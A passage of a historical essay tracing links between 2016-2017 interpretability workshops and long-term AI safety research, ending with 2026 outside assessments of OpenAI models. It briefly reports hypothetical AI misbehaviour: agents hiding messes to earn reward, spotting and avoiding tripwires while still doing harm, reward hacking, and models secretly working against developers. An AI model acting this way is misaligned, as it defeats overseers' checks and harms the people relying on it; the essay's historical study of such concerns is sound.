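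| Strategy | Example from engineering | Version for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Use readable models and leave out features that don't cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A structure that can bear more than its planned load | Prepare for conditions worse than those in the training data |
| Safe fail | A train that stops if the driver lets go of a switch | Let the model decline to answer and have a person decide |
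| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and posted warnings | Guide users through the software, and publish code and data for inspection |

Varshney treated interpretability as only part of one safety strategy. He accepted that a readable model might be less accurate when new cases resemble the training data, but thought the gain in safety could be worth it.

The safety reserve can be put into numbers. Let *θ* stand for conditions that the developer doesn't know in advance. Varshney suggested choosing the model *h* that keeps this quantity small:

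$$\max_{\theta} \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^{*}(\theta)}$$

*R* is the model's expected loss under those conditions, and *R\** is the expected loss of the best possible model for them. Suppose a hospital doesn't know whether next year's patients will resemble this year's or be much older. The best achievable error rates are 4% for similar patients and 10% for older ones. Model A would have error rates of 4% and 20%, and Model B would have 6% and 12%. At worst, Model A makes twice as many errors as the best possible model and Model B makes 1.5 times as many, so this rule picks Model B, even though Model A is better if next year's patients resemble this year's.

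Developers usually set a model to decline to answer when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers, such as low and high risk. But if the training data contains no similar patients, the boundary in that region is mostly a guess, so a patient can be far from it and get a confident answer based on little evidence. Varshney recommended always referring cases with unusual combinations of features to a person.

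Amodei and colleagues worried about the same kind of overconfidence, which some of them had seen in speech recognition. A system trained on clear recordings would do badly on noisy ones and still be highly confident. They too suggested asking people for help, but their remedies for changed conditions were mostly statistical and didn't include having someone examine how the model worked.

One of these remedies is to reweight the training data. If children make up 1% of the training patients and 10% of the new ones, a developer can count each child's record ten times as heavily. This works only if children with the same symptoms still have the same chance of each outcome. That assumption fails for Caruana's asthma patients, because sending them home changes their chance of dying. Reweighting the old records would not reveal this danger, but a doctor who read the model could spot it. Amodei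 and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption is strong and can't be tested, and that a system relying on it might fail without anyone noticing.

A bigger difference between Varshney's concerns and those of Amodei and colleagues is that the latter included systems that can defeat the checks people put on them, such as a robot that learns to get its reward by hiding messes. The hazards in Varshney's paper come from misleading data, unusual cases and careless use. Amodei and colleagues suggested planting weaknesses in an agent's surroundings as tripwires, so that people would notice if it exploited them. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent might identify the tripwire, avoid it, and carry on doing harm in less obvious ways. Neither Varshney's paper nor the hybrid model deals with such an agent.

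A follow-up from October 2016, *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, keeps Varshney's definition and applies it to machines controlled by software, decisions about people, and products built on data. It argues that wherever serious harm is possible, either the training or the people and procedures around the model must reduce uncertainty as well as risk. This approach suited a workshop because attendees could accept it without having any opinion about superintelligence.

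### People with roles in both groups

Several other people had links to both interpretability and long-term safety. In December 2015, Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan organised a NIPS symposium called Algorithms Among Us, with help from Krakovna and others at her institute. Its panels discussed the near-term effects of AI, when general AI might arrive, and research priorities for making AI beneficial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). Percy Liang gave a talk there, "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI", which Amodei and colleagues cited the following year.

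| Person | Role at the four interpretability meetings | Link to work on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria Krakovna | Presented a paper in New York | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute and joined DeepMind's safety team |
| Adrian Weller | Co-organised the Sydney workshop and moderated its panel | Co-organised Algorithms Among Us and Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
| Percy Liang | Invited speaker in New York | Spoke at Algorithms Among Us and co-organised Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
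| Finale Doshi-Velez | Co-wrote a paper for New York and spoke in Barcelona | Advised Krakovna and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| Jason Yosinski | Co-organised the Long Beach symposium | Led work that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites on transparency |
| Yann LeCun | Argued against interpretability in Long Beach | Took part in Algorithms Among Us |

These links vary considerably in strength. Krakovna has publicly connected her concern about advanced AI with her choice of research. Yosinski's only link is a citation made by others. LeCun, who is also in the table, took part in a symposium that discussed general AI but later argued that machine learning didn't need interpretability, so a speaker list is limited evidence of what the speakers believed.

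Weller had the most roles, and organising two series of events that covered long-term questions takes more commitment than giving a talk, but this doesn't establish why he worked on interpretability. A month before the Long Beach symposium, Weller and Hesham (2017) gave a practical reason in a Cambridge talk, *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, saying that people often considered interpretability crucial for using intelligent systems in the real world. They had found more than 20,000 publications on the subject from the previous five years, but little agreement on what it was or how to measure it.

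The Future of Life Institute also supported Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a grant, although the paper included only that one question about interpretability.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites at least five works by Liang, one of them written with Steinhardt, on estimating a model's error rate without knowing the right answers. It also cites work by Lipton and by four speakers from the interpretability meetings: Susan Athey, David Sontag, Bernhard Schölkopf and Jerry Zhu. But it cites all five on subjects other than interpretability, such as cause and effect, attacks on training data, and privacy. The two groups shared many technical interests, but interpretability was not yet the main one.

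### The workshop on safety-critical environments

The same week as the Long Beach symposium, NIPS hosted a workshop called Transparent and Interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments. Its name, like the title of MIRI's post, used "safety critical", an engineering term for systems whose failure can cause serious harm. The organisers were mainly concerned with current uses of machine learning. They pointed out that European data-protection law might make it risky to use models nobody could understand, and they wanted to know how to involve experts from each field in making models clearer.

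Doshi-Velez, Weller, Suchi Saria and Amodei gave invited talks. In *The Role of Explanation in Holding AIs Accountable*, Doshi-Velez (2017) started with the difficulties of using AI in healthcare, where she considered explanation essential. She then discussed the role of explanations in holding AI systems and their creators legally accountable, and invited the audience to discuss how their own work should be regulated by governments.

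Weller spoke about the harms that transparency can cause. Saria (2017) challenged the whole workshop with the title of a talk, *Is interpretability and explainability enough for safe and reliable decision making?* The question also matters for long-term safety, since a person may fully understand a system and still be unable to stop it from doing harm.

Amodei's talk is the most direct link between this workshop and research on advanced AI, as he was lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the year before. But the conference website lists the talk only as *Invited talk 6*, with no title or abstract (Amodei, 2017), so he may have discussed far more capable future systems or the kinds of accidents the other speakers had in mind.

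## How far did the meetings give AI safety a place at mainstream conferences?

Long-term safety gained a place at both ICML and NIPS in 2016 and 2017, mainly through another series of workshops, which people worried about advanced AI helped to organise and pay for. The evidence that it got in through interpretability is fairly weak, although Krakovna, Weller, Liang and a few others had links to both the interpretability and safety groups.

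### Counting the word "safety"

Paper titles are a rough test of how often participants used the word "safety". None of the 58 papers in the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, the Sydney proceedings by Kim and colleagues, or the proceedings of the NIPS symposium has the word in its title.

The organisers used "safe" or "safely" only in their 2017 descriptions. They seem to mean near-term safety each time, although "safe AI", which the Long Beach description lists as a related field, could cover almost anything. The talk abstracts that NIPS printed for Barcelona in 2016 don't mention safety either.

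Some of the papers soon appeared at larger venues, and the choice of venues also suggests that their concerns were near-term. A Sydney paper on active learning, in which a model chooses the examples it most needs people to label, appeared at a conference on fairness and accountability in early 2018. A Long Beach paper on detecting bias went to a conference on AI, ethics and society. Another, on models that learn when to hand a decision to somebody else, appeared in the main programme of NIPS in 2018. Its title mentioned fairness and accuracy, though handing over difficult cases is also one of the safety strategies Varshney recommended.

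An interest in safety may not show in a paper's title or abstract. Doshi-Velez didn't mention safety in her Barcelona abstract, although it was prominent in her paper with Kim two months later. Maya Gupta wrote in her abstract that building common sense into a model is especially important when new cases differ from the training data. Amodei and colleagues had included much the same problem among their five AI safety problems, but Gupta was thinking of models that learn from people's clicks.

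The test would also have missed a workshop that certainly involved people worried about advanced AI. Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, invited papers for the New York edition of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild without using the words "safe" or "safety". But two of the workshop's six organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at MIRI, and Steinhardt asked for ways to make AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run". MIRI used almost the same phrase for its own series of talks and workshops that summer.

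That series, described in MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*, began in Berkeley on 27 May 2016 and ended just before ICML. Its first week was about transparency because, according to MIRI, people often can't understand an AI system's internal states and reasoning, which makes its behaviour harder to predict and its errors harder to correct. So safety-motivated researchers were discussing interpretability among themselves a few weeks before Kim, Malioutov and Varshney held the first WHI. The descriptions of the four interpretability meetings don't contain a phrase like "beneficial in the long run", which is better evidence than the absence of the word "safety".

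### What Krakovna saw

In her report on NIPS 2016, Krakovna picked out six papers as relevant to long-term safety. Two were in the main programme, one was at a workshop on deep reinforcement learning, and three were at another workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. None came from the interpretability workshop in Barcelona. Krakovna had presented interpretability research in New York, so she would probably have noticed any long-term safety work at that workshop.

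Most of the six papers related to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. One main-programme paper was about a robot that learns from a person deliberately teaching it, for instance by showing it how to make coffee instead of just making coffee in front of it. Krakovna thought inverse reinforcement learning was a promising approach but hoped for more variety the next year.

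Six months after questioning the meaning of interpretability at WHI, Lipton had a paper with four colleagues at the Reliable workshop. It studied game-playing programs that learn to avoid a disaster, stop encountering it, gradually forget it, and then repeat the mistake. The proposed remedy was a second model that estimates how likely each situation is to lead to a catastrophe within a certain number of steps. The Reliable workshop was a sensible choice for this work because the method doesn't produce explanations. Lipton's participation in both workshops also shows that a researcher could work on interpretability and safety without combining them.

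Krakovna was more optimistic a year later. In her report on NIPS 2017, she wrote that near-term safety was now mainstream and that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". She placed the debate between Caruana and LeCun on the near-term side. As a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, she wanted long-term safety to become mainstream and may have been quick to see signs of it. But that makes her classification of the interpretability meetings as near-term more convincing, because she had reason to count them as long-term safety if she could.

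Some researchers used interpretability as an argument against long-term AI safety work. *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018) described a complaint Krakovna often heard, that worrying about superintelligence distracted people from some "real" present problem, such as algorithmic bias, unemployment, data privacy or interpretability. She questioned whether the two kinds of work competed, and for what resources. The complaint would make little sense to someone who thought of interpretability as preparation for superintelligence, so evidently many people in machine learning didn't think of it that way in January 2018.

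### The workshop that did cover long-term safety

*Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* introduced the subject through problems that any engineer would recognise, with self-driving cars and surgical robots as examples. At NIPS, it also asked how to build autonomous systems safely "on a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible". This is a long-term question, or close to one, but a reader who cared only about cars could still take it seriously.

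The topics changed between editions. The table also includes Aligned Artificial Intelligence, a NIPS 2017 workshop with some of the same organisers.

| Workshop | Date | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, New York | June 2016 | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring |
| Reliable, Barcelona | December 2016 | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring |
| Reliable, Sydney | August 2017 | Robustness, awareness, adaptation |
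| Aligned AI, Long Beach | December 2017 | Learning what people want, reliable engineering, limits on rationality and information |

Robustness here means coping with unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and awareness means that a system can recognise when its own predictions are unreliable. Value learning, the most obviously long-term topic, appeared in the Barcelona call, also titled *CfP*. Steinhardt (2016) asked there how a system should act when it is unsure about its values, and how to make sure it reflects its users' values. ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* doesn't list value learning among the main topics for Sydney, so long-term safety didn't become steadily more prominent.

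Monitoring was the topic closest to interpretability. The organisers in New York wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether a large system was still working well, and to have the tools to intervene if it wasn't. At least one paper there would have fitted easily into WHI. In it, Gabriel Cadamuro, Ran Gilad-Bachrach and Jerry Zhu (who later spoke at the Long Beach symposium) looked for a small set of training examples whose labels, if changed, would correct a model's mistake. Koh and Liang cited the paper as related work the following year.

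The Reliable workshop also had backers with a declared interest in advanced AI. For Barcelona, Steinhardt thanked Open Philanthropy, a foundation that made many early grants for work on AI risk, and two research centres linked to Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER said on its website that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. It counted 29 papers in Barcelona and described all of them as work on AI safety.

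That count is probably too high. A sponsor benefits from a broad definition, and a paper on corrupted training data, for example, might have been written without advanced AI in mind. But CSER stated its goal, while the organisers of the interpretability meetings don't mention a similar one in their descriptions or calls for papers. They don't name any sponsors there either, although workshops often thank sponsors only on their own websites.

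By December 2017, researchers concerned with long-term AI safety had started to use their own vocabulary. Three of the five organisers of the Aligned AI workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt and David Duvenaud, had also organised the Barcelona workshop on reliability. In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues wrote openly about giving machines goals that match those of their users and of society. They warned that learning systems sometimes "hack" their reward, getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

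The organisers of the Aligned AI workshop also mentioned "transparency to human inspection" as one of several ways to engineer reliable systems. Interpretability therefore had a small place in long-term safety at NIPS in 2017, but it was these organisers who had put it there. Their workshop took place two days after the interpretability symposium, and the two events had no organisers in common.

### Where safety money reached interpretability

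Funding is a stronger link. In their paper on influence functions, Koh and Liang acknowledged funding from a Future of Life Research Award and a Microsoft fellowship, and thanked Steinhardt for his comments. The Future of Life Institute later published an interview with Liang in a series about its research awards. According to Marquart's *Transparent and Interpretable AI* (2018), Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded the institute's AI safety grants.

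Donors who worried about advanced AI had helped pay for interpretability research in ICML's main programme. Koh also spoke at WHI that week (*Invited Talk*, 2017), so a long-term safety organisation had supported one of the workshop's speakers, at least indirectly.

But Koh and Liang didn't present their paper as long-term safety research. Anyone at WHI could have given their three reasons for wanting explanations. They hoped explanations would help people improve models, discover new science, and tell those affected by a decision why a model had made it. For the last reason, they cited Goodman and Flaxman on European law.

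Liang talked more about safety in the interview, perhaps because of its publisher. He complained that developers usually measure a system's average accuracy, which he called "not a good interface for AI safety". Someone who asks a program how many painkillers to take is better off with "I don't know" than with a guess from a system that is right 80% of the time. He also raised a worry close to the value learning problem from Barcelona, though he applied it to self-driving cars, which could do well in tests without understanding the human values behind the behaviour they had learned.

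The donors may have been content with this, since a grant for near-term work can also attract capable researchers to a new subject. It is hard to know whether Koh and Liang would have done the same research without the award. They had another source of funding, and influence functions have uses outside AI safety, such as finding mislabelled emails.

### Why interest grew

In December 2017, the news site Axios asked nine people in and around AI to name the year's most important story for its article *The biggest AI stories of 2017*. Been Kim, by then at Google Brain, was the only one who chose interpretability. She described "overwhelming interest" in the subject, citing ICML's first tutorial on it and two related workshops there, as well as a symposium, two workshops and a couple of talks in the main programme at NIPS. She expected more tutorials in 2018, including at a computer vision conference.

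Kim had given that ICML tutorial and helped run one of the workshops, so she was partly describing her own success. The whole field was also growing quickly. Attendance at NIPS almost doubled between 2014 and 2015, to nearly 4,000, according to the Future of Life Institute, and reached almost 6,000 in 2016. Some of the new interest in interpretability would have come from that growth alone. Judging by the number of papers at each, the interpretability meetings didn't get bigger.

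Kim defined interpretability for Axios as a way to help people understand an AI model's answers, and didn't connect it with advanced AI. None of the other eight chose long-term safety as the story of the year either. Richard Socher of Salesforce chose the attention to ethics at NIPS and mentioned transparency as one of the values AI depended on.

There are several other explanations for the growth:

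- **Deep learning.** This fits the timing best. The organisers of both NIPS meetings began their descriptions with the recent successes of deep networks, and in 2017 NIPS referred to an "explosion of interest" in interpreting them since. At WHI, ICML made a similar connection in 2016.
- **Medicine.** Caruana's pneumonia project dated from the mid-1990s, so medicine can't explain why interest rose when it did. But it gave researchers a convincing example once black boxes had become accurate enough for hospitals to want them. In February 2017, Caruana told a general scientific audience that using such models in healthcare could be dangerous despite their accuracy.
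- **Public acceptance.** Caruana was speaking at a session of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. AAAS's *Beyond the Black Box* (2017) warns that people might be slow to accept machine learning if they couldn't understand it. A company could care about this without having any opinion on safety.
- **European law.** The EU adopted its data-protection regulation in 2016 and applied it from May 2018. The dispute over a right to explanation therefore came with a deadline.
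- **Military funding.** DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for an Explainable AI programme in August 2016. This was too late to have inspired the New York workshop, but the money probably added to the growth in 2017.

Concern about advanced AI also fits the timing of the meetings, since the Future of Life Institute announced its first grants in 2015 and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016. But it is much harder to find in what participants wrote. Without that concern, WHI might have lost Krakovna's paper and Koh and Liang might have needed another grant, but all four meetings would probably still have taken place with nearly the same speakers. There might not have been enough interest to hold any of them without the success of deep learning.

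### Did the connection last?

WHI itself didn't move towards long-term safety. For the fifth workshop in 2020, Weller and colleagues kept the sentence from 2016 about what an exciting time it was to study interpretable machine learning. They replaced the mention of doctors and judges, and the word "safely", with a claim that interpretability could connect machine learning with other parts of AI, such as reasoning and planning.

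A year earlier, Krakovna had brought the subjects together at another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). She and her co-organisers wanted their Safe ML workshop to unite researchers on near-term and long-term safety. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) divides safety into three parts that cover both: specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). Interpretability came under assurance, along with privacy and ways to interrupt a system.

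In the invited talk on assurance, Rudin repeated her argument that interpretable models needn't be less accurate. She added that interpretability helps with research problems in every area of safety, and the panellists agreed. But someone on the panels warned that near-term and long-term problems are often more alike than their solutions, so a method that works on today's systems may not be general enough for later ones.

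About 100 people came. Krakovna sorted the 35 accepted papers as follows:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Inputs altered to fool a model | 14 |
| Long-term safety | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other work on robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

She counted all five interpretability papers as near-term. One of the long-term papers, by contrast, describes a hypothetical household robot built to predict whether its owner will want coffee, which wakes the owner early because that makes the prediction easier. None of the four methods from the 2016 and 2017 meetings was designed for a system that changes the world to make its own predictions come true. Krakovna and her colleagues had given interpretability an official place in a safety workshop, but the papers did not yet cover what they had planned.

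Mechanistic interpretability gained a place at mainstream conferences later, and mostly not through the four interpretability meetings. ICML hosted a workshop under that name in July 2024 and NeurIPS hosted one in December 2025, both with Neel Nanda as an organiser. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that many people came to the field because they feared advanced AI. Technically, it grew largely out of Olah's work on visualising image networks. Olah was an invited speaker at ICML's visualisation workshop in 2016, so the field does have roots at the mainstream conferences of that period.

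The meetings contributed some methods and standards, such as influence functions and Doshi-Velez and Kim's ways of testing explanations. But researchers would probably have wanted to inspect powerful models for signs of deception even if nobody had organised WHI.

AI companies have since begun to include this kind of inspection in their safety work. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability. According to the OpenAI text quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs, find faults and check alignment.

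The other three will rely more on behaviour and records:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

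In Long Beach, Caruana pointed out that a test can itself be faulty, and his remedy was to read the model. METR's and Transluce's assessments follow up his point about faulty tests, and Transluce plans to review the tests. Goodfire will come closer to his remedy, although its researchers will be reading a network that wasn't designed to be readable.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the extra help with interpretability, but argued that the programme as a whole fell short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Goodfire may well help OpenAI find and fix problems, but outsiders will have less evidence about whether OpenAI's models are safe.
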